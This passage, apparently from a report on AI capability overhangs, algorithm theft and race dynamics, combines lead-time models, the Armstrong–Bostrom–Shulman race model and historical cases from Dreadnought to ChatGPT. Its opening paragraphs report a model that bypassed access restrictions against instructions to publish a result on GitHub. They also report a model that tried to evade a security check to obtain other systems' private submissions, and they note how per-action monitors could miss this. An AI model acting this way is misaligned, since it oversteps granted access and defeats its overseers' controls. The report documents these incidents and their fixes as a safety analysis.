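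None of the 44 attack vectors specifically describes an agent that publishes a result on its own initiative, although the workshop's coding scheme had a category for misaligned AI that leaks data. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. The company was using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, to test a model that can work alone for long periods. The model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters.

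OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on Slack, the chat service the company uses. The contest's instructions asked entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, got around restrictions that should have blocked outside access, and posted the method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it.

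This leak helped others. Six successive record entries, which cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, all cite the model's submission. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. Claude found the post, used the method and credited the source. The citations don't show how much of each record came from the leaked idea. A trick for training a tiny model also has little commercial value, but a more valuable result could have leaked the same way, without being stolen.

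Agents may also look for other people's results. In another case OpenAI describes, a model found that other systems had privately submitted solutions to its problem, and it tried to recover them. When a security check stopped the first attempt, the model tried to get around the check. A monitor that checked actions one at a time could miss what the model was trying to do, because each action could look harmless by itself.

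OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like these, trained it to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews its whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the unwanted behaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

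## What stolen algorithms are worth, and how they could start a race

The other entrants in the NanoGPT contest could use the leaked method immediately because they were already training the same tiny model. A rival that obtained a frontier laboratory's unused results would have more work to do before it gained anything. In its study of algorithmic insights, RAND warns that stealing them could let an adversary make years of AI progress in less time, though the time saved depends on what else the thief has.

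### What a recipient needs besides the insight

To benefit from stolen algorithms, a recipient needs computing power above all. A better method lowers the cost of a training run, but an organisation without a large cluster of chips still can't afford one. It also can't properly test methods whose benefit appears only at large scale. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month account of AI development, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia gains little because it has no notable AI project of its own.

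Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better training data. If so, a stolen description of a training method would leave out much of what made the method work, and the data are far too large to memorize or photograph. This protects a laboratory only partly, because the instructions for filtering or generating good data may fit on a few pages.

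The recipient also needs engineers who have trained large models and can adapt the method to different chips and a different codebase. Finally, it needs time for tests and a full training run.

An established rival already has nearly all of this. The most worrying recipient is therefore a laboratory or country that is about a year behind and lacks mainly the insights.

### How much of a lead a theft removes

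The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a leader and a follower both increase their effective compute fifteenfold a year. The leader has 10 times the training compute and algorithms that are 8 times as efficient, which puts it 80 times ahead. If G is the gap and g is yearly growth, the lead in months is

12 × ln G / ln g

| Situation | Gap | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 10 × 8 = 80 | 19 months |
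| The follower steals the algorithms in use | 10 | 10 months |
| It also steals a threefold gain that the leader has not used | 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3 | 5 months |

The last row shows how far the follower is behind the leader's current system. The leader can restore its lead to 10 months by building the threefold gain into a new system. Before the theft, it could leave those results unused and still be 19 months ahead, but after the theft, leaving them unused means losing half of its remaining lead.

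The follower might not have a matching system after five months, because it must also learn to use what it stole. It can do much of that while it waits for more chips, so if learning takes four months, it may add little delay. But if learning takes 15 months, the theft saves only about four of the original 19 months.

The growth rate affects the number of months but not the proportions. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts past growth in effective compute at roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, the three leads would be 23, 12 and 6 months. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year and computing power fourfold, they would be 17, 9 and 5 months. In both cases, stealing the algorithms in use removes just under half of the lead, and stealing the larger haul removes almost three quarters.

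The example also assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. A leader with better AI researchers would probably grow faster, so by the time the follower reached the leader's old level, the leader would have improved further. But if the leader had stopped improving its system, the level the follower needed to reach would stay the same.

### How fast followers catch up without stealing

Leads in AI may already be so short that theft would change little. The most dramatic evidence for this objection comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a range of scores on a combined benchmark, it identifies the models that reached that score with less training compute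 than any earlier model, then fits a line through them.

The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Taking other research into account, the author's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

These rates describe catching up, which means repeating an earlier achievement with less compute. They are higher than the threefold and sixfold estimates partly because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. They are also uncertain, since the main results of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* include rates from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold for individual scores. A critic in the comments noted that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training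 compute by using more compute for each answer. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low for catching up, and forecast that the compute needed to reach one high score would fall about 13-fold over the following year.

Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if the closed model is not significantly better. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months.

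Other measures give a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The real gap may be larger, since *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would raise Epoch's estimate of four months to nearly eight.

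DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with far fewer chips than its American rivals, is the best-known follower. Its R1 model appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, whereas open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of R1 used roughly an eighth of the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, and scored about the same. Over the year to December 2025, DeepSeek raised its score by 13 points while the estimated training compute of its models grew by only about a quarter.

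Models with similar scores may not be similarly useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, although they rate the open models of summer 2026 much higher.

This evidence does lower the value of stealing methods that a leader already uses. In the example of the 80-fold lead, if the follower's computing power grows fourfold a year and its efficiency improves at MIRI's catch-up rate of 20-fold a year, it closes the whole gap in 12 months without stealing anything. If it steals the algorithms in use, it is still 10 times behind in computing power. If its extra speed came entirely from copying the leader, it now has nothing left to copy and returns to the ordinary fifteenfold rate, so it needs 10 months to close the remaining gap. The theft saves two months, compared with nine in the original example.

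Rivals can't copy unused results from a product. A thief that also took the threefold gain would be 5 months behind instead of 12. The measured lags also compare released models, so they are weak evidence of how far ahead a laboratory is in private. Short public leads are a good reason to worry less about theft from a laboratory that uses everything it finds, but a much weaker reason if the laboratory has been leaving results unused.

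### The race to the precipice

A shorter lead matters because it may change how carefully the leader behaves. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this with several teams that compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

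c − s

finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At an e of 0 a team does not care who wins, and at an e of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will therefore try to overtake if

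s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ / e

To stay in front, the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e. At that level the follower has nothing to gain by taking more risk, so neither side wants to change its choice. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still stay in front.

We can fit the lead-time example into this model by inventing one more number, the extra time a fully cautious project takes compared with a reckless one. If that is 20 months, a 10-month lead corresponds to a Δ of 0.5.

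| Leader's lead | Δ | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 months | 0.95 | 5% | 0% |
| 10 months | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 months | 0.25 | 75% | 50% |

If enmity between the two sides is moderate, the leader can lose nine months of its lead and still take every precaution, but if each side sees the other's victory as a catastrophe, losing those nine months raises the risk tenfold.

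More information also makes the race more dangerous in most versions of the model. With two teams, an e of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if no team knows any capability, including its own. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and to 42% if everyone knows everything. Under full information, a leader that finds a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. When nobody knows who is close, a small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning too little to justify the danger.

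The risk also rises with the number of teams. With five teams instead of two, it goes from zero to 60% without information and from 42% to 67% with full information. A leak that reached several capable rivals could therefore do more harm than a theft by one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. Most of those programmes would lack the chips to use a frontier laboratory's results, which limits how many new competitors a leak could create.

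The percentages should not be taken literally, because in the model teams cannot stop, negotiate or sabotage one another, they all agree on the size of the danger, and only the winner's precautions matter. A leader with a conscience might also accept a greater chance of losing than the model allows. But the central mechanism requires only that both sides care a great deal about finishing first.

### From a leak to a race

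In the model, either everyone knows the size of the lead or nobody does. But after a theft, the thief knows what it has copied, while the leader may know only that somebody entered its systems, or may have noticed nothing.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, reports a poll in which ten participants gave a 47% chance that the US government would discover a state's theft of model weights within a month. Stolen insights would be harder to detect because they are much smaller than weights.

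A leader that discovers a break-in but cannot tell what was copied has to decide how much lead to plan for. If it wants to be sure of staying ahead, it must assume the largest plausible loss, which leaves 5 months of lead in the example, even if the thief copied nothing useful. A leader that never notices the break-in makes the opposite mistake and keeps waiting as if it still had 19 months.

Expectations about the other side can then start a race even without a theft. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the choice two countries face, as supporters of racing see it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of cognitive work. If neither country races, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each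 country scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

A leak matters more if both sides would prefer to wait as long as the other waits. Suppose the danger of rushing reduces the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. These numbers are again invented. If p is the probability that the other side races, waiting is worth

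3(1 − p)

and racing is worth

2.5(1 − p) + p

Racing is the better choice once p exceeds one third. A theft can push p above that level without changing either side's payoffs. The leader may reason that a rival would be unlikely to steal results it didn't mean to use, while the thief may expect the leader to hurry once it discovers the loss. An overhang makes both fears more plausible, because each side knows that the other could build a much stronger system soon after deciding to.

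*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind, without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices added to a private risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results link unsafe behaviour to the opponent's choices, the participants' own early choices and the fear of falling behind, and suggest that attitudes to risk alone do not explain it. A two-person game is weak evidence of how governments or companies would behave, but a laboratory that had just lost most of its lead would face the same kinds of pressure.

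Once a race starts, caution becomes harder to restore. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing would leave less time for alignment research, draw money and people away from safety work, and increase secrecy. Secrecy would make it harder for either side to see that the other had slowed down.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that shows how these steps might connect, although it is not evidence that they will. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The scenario assumes that Chinese intelligence has kept up with OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years, but DeepCent is still behind because it has fewer chips and weaker AI researchers.

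In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. An AI monitor detects the unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do no serious immediate damage because China has already isolated its main data centre from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. DeepCent hurries to use Agent-2 for its own research, while OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of the same model to make discoveries, which it builds into Agent-3 by March.

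In the story, the theft intensifies a race that had already begun. OpenBrain was updating its model every day, so it had no year-long stock of unused results to lose. It showed less restraint before the theft than the laboratory that leaves its results unused, and the most valuable thing stolen from it was a working AI researcher. A rival gains extra research labour as soon as it can run stolen weights, but it has to build something with stolen insights before they help.

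The scenario also illustrates the objection about short leads. People who worked on the forecast thought that China would not try to steal weights a second time, because it was by then only two or three months behind and the likely gain was no longer enough to justify another attempt.

Dean supports the assumptions about theft with polls of attendees at AI security workshops. In one, 21 of 27 agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier model weights from a US company before 2030. In another, ten respondents gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers on a US government project would include a foreign spy or a coerced employee, even if the government had selected the group to avoid this. The equivalent figure for China was 32%. People who attend such workshops probably take the threat more seriously than most, and ten answers are too few to show with much confidence that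 the two countries differ.

### Whether rivals have to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. In their view, supporters of a race underestimate how much it would add to several dangers, such as loss of control over AI, misuse by whoever controls it, and preventive war. Supporters may also overestimate what the winner would gain, which they expect to be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. If winning didn't bring that advantage, a country that fell behind might catch up later, so losing would be much less frightening.

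They accept that racing might be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but think such certainty is unrealistic and that a country's own behaviour affects what its opponent does. This matters after a theft, because a government may steal research as insurance before deciding whether to build anything. If the victim then starts a crash programme, the thief may decide to build. The argument is less persuasive when one side thinks the dangers are small, because that side still sees the situation as the original prisoner's dilemma.

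*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead. If one state tries to gain AI dominance alone, its rivals have reason to fear both that it will succeed and that it will lose control of its AI. They can therefore threaten to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the AI superpowers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they propose that states communicate clearly how they would escalate, be more transparent about their data centres, and build them far from population centres.

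After a leak, sabotage could delay the training run in which a rival planned to use the stolen results, but the rival would still have them. A successful theft may also make cyber sabotage less effective. Respondents to Dean's poll estimated that, to gain at least one extra month of lead from three months of sabotage, the United States would need an AI able to handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as China's AI could. If China had nearly caught up, the United States would not have that advantage, and the remaining options would include physical attacks that could start a war.

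Hendrycks and colleagues would use espionage to detect dangerous projects, but a spy who can confirm that a rival is preparing a large training run may also be able to copy the rival's methods. *Refining MAIM*, published by the MIRI Technical Governance Team in April 2025, looks for changes the proposal would need before deterrence could work.

Theft might instead calm a race by making the two sides more equal. A state that fears a rival's monopoly has a reason to rush or attack, and that reason weakens if neither side can expect to dominate. Equal rivals might also find it easier to accept the same limits, since neither would be giving up a lead.

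The race model gives this hope little support when enmity is high, because a leader with no margin takes no precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries could build trust and so reduce enmity. In the lead-time example, if sharing cut the lead to 10 months and enmity to 0.25, the leader could still choose complete safety. A theft would also shorten the lead, but it would probably increase enmity. If enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the risk of disaster would go from zero to 50%.

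Sharing the same algorithms would also not make the two sides equally powerful. In the example, the follower still has only a tenth of the leader's training compute after the theft. The leader could use that advantage to pull ahead again, and the follower would know it. Parity would also calm them only if both sides believed they were level, and a follower that hides what it stole gives the leader no reason to believe this.

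## Historical cases of sudden jumps

The argument about capability overhangs has so far relied mostly on models and invented numbers. History provides a rough check, because wars, treaties, secrecy and caution have held back other technologies, and some of these advanced suddenly when the restraint ended. Each case study below covers what held the technology back, what accumulated in the meantime, what ended the restraint, how large and fast the jump was, and where the comparison with AI fails.

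### A search for earlier overhangs

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), researcher Jeffrey Heninger answered the title question "No."

Heninger considered technologies that depend heavily on one input, as cars depend on engines and AI on chips. For an overhang to form, something external, such as a law or a war, must stop progress in the technology while the input keeps improving. When the restraint ends, progress should be unusually fast until the technology returns to its old trend. This definition fits compute overhang well but algorithmic overhang less well, because in an algorithmic overhang the research continues and only its use stops.

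He looked through several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies, which mostly tracks cost and production over time, and from AI Impacts' own 21 case studies of possibly abrupt progress. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

The graph of fibre-optic cable capacity had the most suitable shape, with a stall followed by a jump back to the old trend. Heninger rejected it because the stall had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a bigger improvement. Although this makes the case a poor precedent for a ban, it is a useful one for a laboratory whose results work only in combination.

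Alcohol fitted the definition better, since the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. Heninger found no good data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price. He also noted that advocates of lighter nuclear regulation hope for prices about ten times lower, as in the 1960s. If they believed in overhangs, they would extend that decade's trend and expect a millionfold drop.

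AI Impacts suggests several reasons overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled people leave a field that no longer looks promising. And a ban on AI would remove one of the main markets for advanced chips, so the chips would improve more slowly.

These reasons are strong when a law stops a whole field for years, but much weaker when a single laboratory leaves its product unchanged while its automated researchers keep working. In that case no law has to be repealed, the AI researchers won't leave the field, and competitors still buy chips.

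### Jet engines and the land speed record

Heninger found one partial case, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. John Cobb raised the record to about 394 miles per hour in 1947, but there was no significant progress after that until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958.

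In 1963 Craig Breedlove beat Cobb's land speed record in a jet-powered car. Over the next two years he and Art Arfons repeatedly took the record from each other, in what Lobner's *Farewell, Craig Breedlove! Thanks for the Inspiration and the Memories* describes as an intense duel. By November 1965 the record was above 600 miles per hour. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year.

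Breedlove's first jet record beat Cobb's by only about 13 miles per hour. Rapid progress began the following year, when several jet cars were competing. Someone watching for an overhang might have dismissed its first sign as an ordinary improvement. Rules had also helped hold the record back, because the governing body for motor sport required a car's engine to drive its wheels. It recognised jet cars only in December 1964, after they had gone much faster than any other car.

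Even this spurt never brought the record back to the trend of 1920 to 1940, and another long stall followed. The case is also a weak guide to AI because the stakes were low. The most expensive record cars cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, and nobody's security or income depended on a faster one. If the stakes had been higher, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car years earlier. Developers have far stronger reasons to use a promising AI method, which should keep most overhangs small unless something equally strong holds them back.

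### HMS *Dreadnought*

The British battleship *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, is a better example of a leader that gave up its restraint. Britain had by far the largest navy, and the Admiralty had long avoided introducing radical new designs, preferring to wait for a rival to innovate and then rely on Britain's shipyards to build more of the new ships, faster. This policy made sense only while Britain was confident of its lead.

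Meanwhile, the ideas for a stronger ship accumulated in public. Existing battleships carried guns of several sizes, which were hard to aim together. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published plans for a ship with twelve heavy guns of one size, and an American officer published a similar proposal the same year. Steam turbines, which were lighter and more reliable than piston engines, were also becoming available.

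Admiral John Fisher, who took charge of the Royal Navy in 1904, put these ideas into one ship. *Dreadnought* could fire eight heavy guns to one side, while other battleships could fire four, and could hold almost 21 knots. Fisher had the ship built in just over a year instead of the usual two, partly by using guns and turrets meant for other ships. The United States did not complete its first ships of this type until early 1910, according to *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), an entry in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

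The new design cost surprisingly little. Ross's *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* cites a contemporary estimate of £1.5 million for a ship of the previous type and an official figure of £1.68 million for *Dreadnought*. On those numbers, Britain doubled the heavy guns it could bring to bear for 12% more money. A former head of naval construction thought the official figure was far too low, but even if the ship cost much more, most of the improvement would still have come from the design.

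*Dreadnought* also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to compete on more equal terms. Historians disagree about whether building it was a mistake. John Brooks argues that one more generation of conventional ships would have kept Britain safe and delayed the race. Ross replies that the navy would have learned nothing from such ships, and that they would have looked inferior as soon as anyone built the new type. He thinks Fisher wanted *Dreadnought* mainly as a demonstration, a step towards replacing battleships with fast battlecruisers and submarines. But the demonstration was so successful that the navy was already ordering more ships like *Dreadnought* when the first battlecruiser was ready for trials in 1908, two years after *Dreadnought* went to sea.

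The naval race with Germany began before *Dreadnought*. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) traces it to German laws of 1898 and 1900, which aimed at a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's. After *Dreadnought*, Germany switched its planned three large ships a year to the new type, then increased the number to four a year in 1908. The law that allowed this increase required Germany to replace battleships and cruisers after 20 years (quoted in Steinberg, *The Novelle of 1908*, 2009). This lower age limit brought forward the orders for new ships.

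Britain had ordered only two dreadnoughts in its 1908 budget, but fear of secret German building led to a public campaign for eight in 1909. Britain kept its lead at great expense, and by 1914 it had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service to Germany's 17, or 45 to 26 counting ships under construction. Many historians of the Royal Navy now think that the German threat mattered less to British policy than traditionally believed, so *Dreadnought* is better evidence that a new design can intensify a race than that it can start one.

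A rival could count the battleships in a foreign dockyard and had years to respond before they were finished. An AI laboratory could build its unused research results into a system within months, and nobody outside the laboratory can count those results. Unlike a battleship, an AI system could also help design its successor.

### The end of the naval treaties

After the war, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battle fleets of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and suspended most battleship construction for ten years. A second treaty extended the suspension to the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, so the others had two years to prepare. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired. In November Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was almost twice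 the old maximum size.

A reader of Heninger's study suggested that the US naval buildup of the early 1940s was the overhang he had missed. By one count, the US Navy grew from about 2.0 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945, nearly sixfold. The reader added that aircraft had improved during the treaty years, so each new aircraft carrier was far more dangerous than one of the same size would have been in 1922. On this account, Japan's war plans failed partly because American strength grew so suddenly.

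Heninger looked up total naval tonnage for many countries from 1865 to 2011. The data appeared to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A specialist in naval history then persuaded him not to trust the data. The figures mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with those in reserve, got some well-known dates wrong, and sometimes seemed to be off by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no data set for the period was accurate even to within a factor of two.

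He also doubted that better data would help, because the size of an industrial country's navy depends mostly on how threatened the country feels. The timing supports him. The great American expansion followed a law that Congress passed in July 1940, after the fall of France and three and a half years after the treaty limits ended. The specialist similarly said that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war.

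Britain's experience fits another of AI Impacts' explanations, that a pause weakens the industry that supplies the input. With few battleships to build, British steelmakers had lost much of their capacity to make armour, and in 1938 the navy had to order some armour from Czechoslovakia. The two battleships begun in January 1937 took about four years to finish. Chip factories would lose capacity in the same way only if a pause in AI greatly reduced demand for chips, and a pause at one laboratory would not.

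### The nuclear test moratorium

The clearest case of a sudden restart is Soviet nuclear testing. In November 1958 the Soviet Union joined the United States and Britain in a halt to nuclear tests. The halt was based on matching promises rather than a treaty, yet it lasted almost three years and survived France's first test in 1960. Weapons laboratories kept designing bombs they could not test at full power, so untried designs accumulated.

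On 10 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Nikita Khrushchev told his leading weapons scientists that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing. The first explosion followed on 1 September. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history, with a yield of about 50 megatons, more than three times that of the largest American test.

| Year | Soviet tests | American tests |
|---|---|---|
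| 1958 | 34 | 77 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 59 | 10 |
| 1962 | 79 | 96 |

If the Soviet Union had continued at its 1958 rate of 34 tests a year, it would have carried out 136 over the next four years. It carried out 138, almost all of them in the last sixteen months. This is very close to the pattern Heninger looked for, a stall followed by a rapid return to the old trend, although he did not consider this case. The match is partly luck, because 1958 was an unusually busy year in which all sides hurried to finish tests before the halt. At the 1957 rate of 16 tests a year, the total would have been only 64, which the Soviet Union far exceeded. The number of tests also measures activity more than ability. The 50-megaton bomb, for example, was too heavy to be of much military use.

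The Soviet Union could prepare in advance because it chose when to resume nuclear testing. The United States, which had to respond, carried out a small underground test within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. In March 1962 President Kennedy explained why he would not simply agree to another halt and stay ready in case the Soviet Union broke it. He said a free society could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never take place.

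Automated research would weaken Kennedy's objection. Automated researchers wouldn't leave out of boredom, and a laboratory could keep them preparing for a restart for as long as it had the chips to run them. An AI developer would therefore find it easier to stay ready than the American weapons laboratories did, and so would its rivals.

### The stolen bomb design

The best-known theft of research results took place while the United States was still building the first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb's design in 1945, and other spies confirmed parts of it. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of that bomb on 29 August 1949, although the CIA had recently estimated that mid-1953 was the most likely date.

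Espionage explains only part of the gap between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the CIA's forecast of 1953, because the CIA had also underestimated Soviet science. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress concluded that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway later estimated that it saved one to two years. Soviet scientists also had their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the American one, and they tested it in September 1951. That test supports the lower estimates, though the scientists had already learned much from building a copy of the American bomb.

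The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima. If it would otherwise have taken five or six years, the stolen results cut the time by between a fifth and a third. Most of those four years went into finding uranium and building reactors to turn it into plutonium, work that no document could replace. Soviet troops found more than a hundred tons of uranium in Germany in 1945, and the physicists who used it thought it saved them about a year, which would make it nearly as valuable as the stolen results.

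A rival AI company that already has its data centres is more like a country that has reactors and plutonium and lacks only a bomb design. The Soviet case may therefore understate how much stolen algorithms would help such a company.

The first Soviet atomic test shows how a country can react when its lead suddenly shrinks. American physicists had discussed a far more powerful hydrogen bomb since 1942, but the government had not made a major effort to build one. In October 1949, after the Soviet test, the government's main scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme, but President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The arrest of the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs two days later increased the pressure, because he had also known about the early hydrogen bomb research.

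Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is probably the closest historical parallel to a laboratory that responds to a rival catching up by building what it had chosen not to build. But the stored results were much less useful than either side might have feared. The early design did not work, and progress depended on a new idea in 1951. The United States tested the first full-scale device in November 1952, nearly three years after the decision. A laboratory that has tested its results, at least on small models, should be able to move faster, though its best idea may also fail at full size.

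### ChatGPT and reasoning models

AI has had two sudden races. One began when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using methods that already existed. The model behind it had finished training early that year, and OpenAI had already described, in its work on InstructGPT, the feedback training that made it useful. Google had shown a conversational model in 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly because it feared embarrassing mistakes. Anthropic had a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, in part to avoid setting off a race.

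ChatGPT gained about a million users in five days, and its competitors soon stopped holding back. Google announced its own chatbot less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. The following day, Microsoft, which had by then agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, announced a chat version of its search engine. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Several companies already had working models, so most of what surprised the public was existing capability that had been hidden. The release changed the companies' beliefs about demand more than it changed their systems' capabilities. It shows how quickly companies can abandon caution once one competitor does, but gives less evidence about how fast a laboratory could turn a stock of unused results into a new model.

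OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, compared with 12% for its existing GPT-4o model. Every major developer knew the main ingredients, reinforcement learning and having a model write out its reasoning, and had a base model strong enough to benefit from them.

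OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users to make the model harder to copy, but DeepSeek previewed a similar model in November 2024 and Google did so in December. DeepSeek published its model's weights and a description of its method in January 2025. Mark Chen, an OpenAI research leader, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, and DeepSeek may have done both.

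OpenAI's o1 suggests that when one laboratory finds a way to get much more out of existing models, its rivals may be only a few months from the same discovery. If so, a laboratory that leaves such a result unused cannot count on remaining the only one that has it for long. OpenAI had not held the o1 results back for years, however, so this case does not show what happens when a laboratory ends a long period of restraint.

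### Stored knowledge and new spending

A jump after a period of restraint can come from knowledge accumulated earlier or from money that arrives afterwards. Only jumps from accumulated knowledge are good evidence for an algorithmic overhang. We can roughly separate the two by estimating how much of the jump would have happened without more spending.

| Case | What held it back | What accumulated | What broke the restraint | Size and speed of the jump | Main source |
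|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | War, scarce jet engines, rules | Better engines | Private access to jets | About 394 to 600 mph, 1963–65 | Knowledge |
| *Dreadnought* | Admiralty policy | Turbines, new gun layouts | Fisher's plans and foreign designs | Twice the heavy guns to one side, in just over a year | Knowledge |
| Naval treaties | Agreed limits | Better aircraft and ship designs | Japan's withdrawal, then war | Nearly six times the US tonnage in five years (disputed) | Spending |
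| Nuclear test halt | Matching promises | Untested designs | Soviet decision | Four years' worth of tests in sixteen months | Both |
| Atomic espionage | Secrecy | US bomb research | Spies | One to two years saved | Both |
| ChatGPT | Caution about release | Working chat models | A rival's popular product | Competing products in two to four months | Spending |
| o1 | Secrecy about the method | Strong base models | A public demonstration | 12% to 74% on one exam; rivals in two to five months | Knowledge |

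On this test, most of *Dreadnought*'s advantage would have remained, but the American wartime fleet would have been a small fraction of its actual size. Spreading o1's methods also took little extra money at first, because developers applied them to models they already had. Soviet testing is harder to classify. The designs had accumulated during the halt, but testing so many of them so quickly took a large and expensive effort.

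In several cases a jump in knowledge led to a much longer spending race. Eight years after *Dreadnought*, Britain and Germany together had 71 ships of the new kind in service or under construction. ChatGPT required little new research, but the investment that followed paid for far larger models. The total effect therefore tends to be larger than the initial jump, and critics can attribute most of the later progress to money while still accepting that accumulated knowledge started the race.

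### Remembered jumps and forgotten endings

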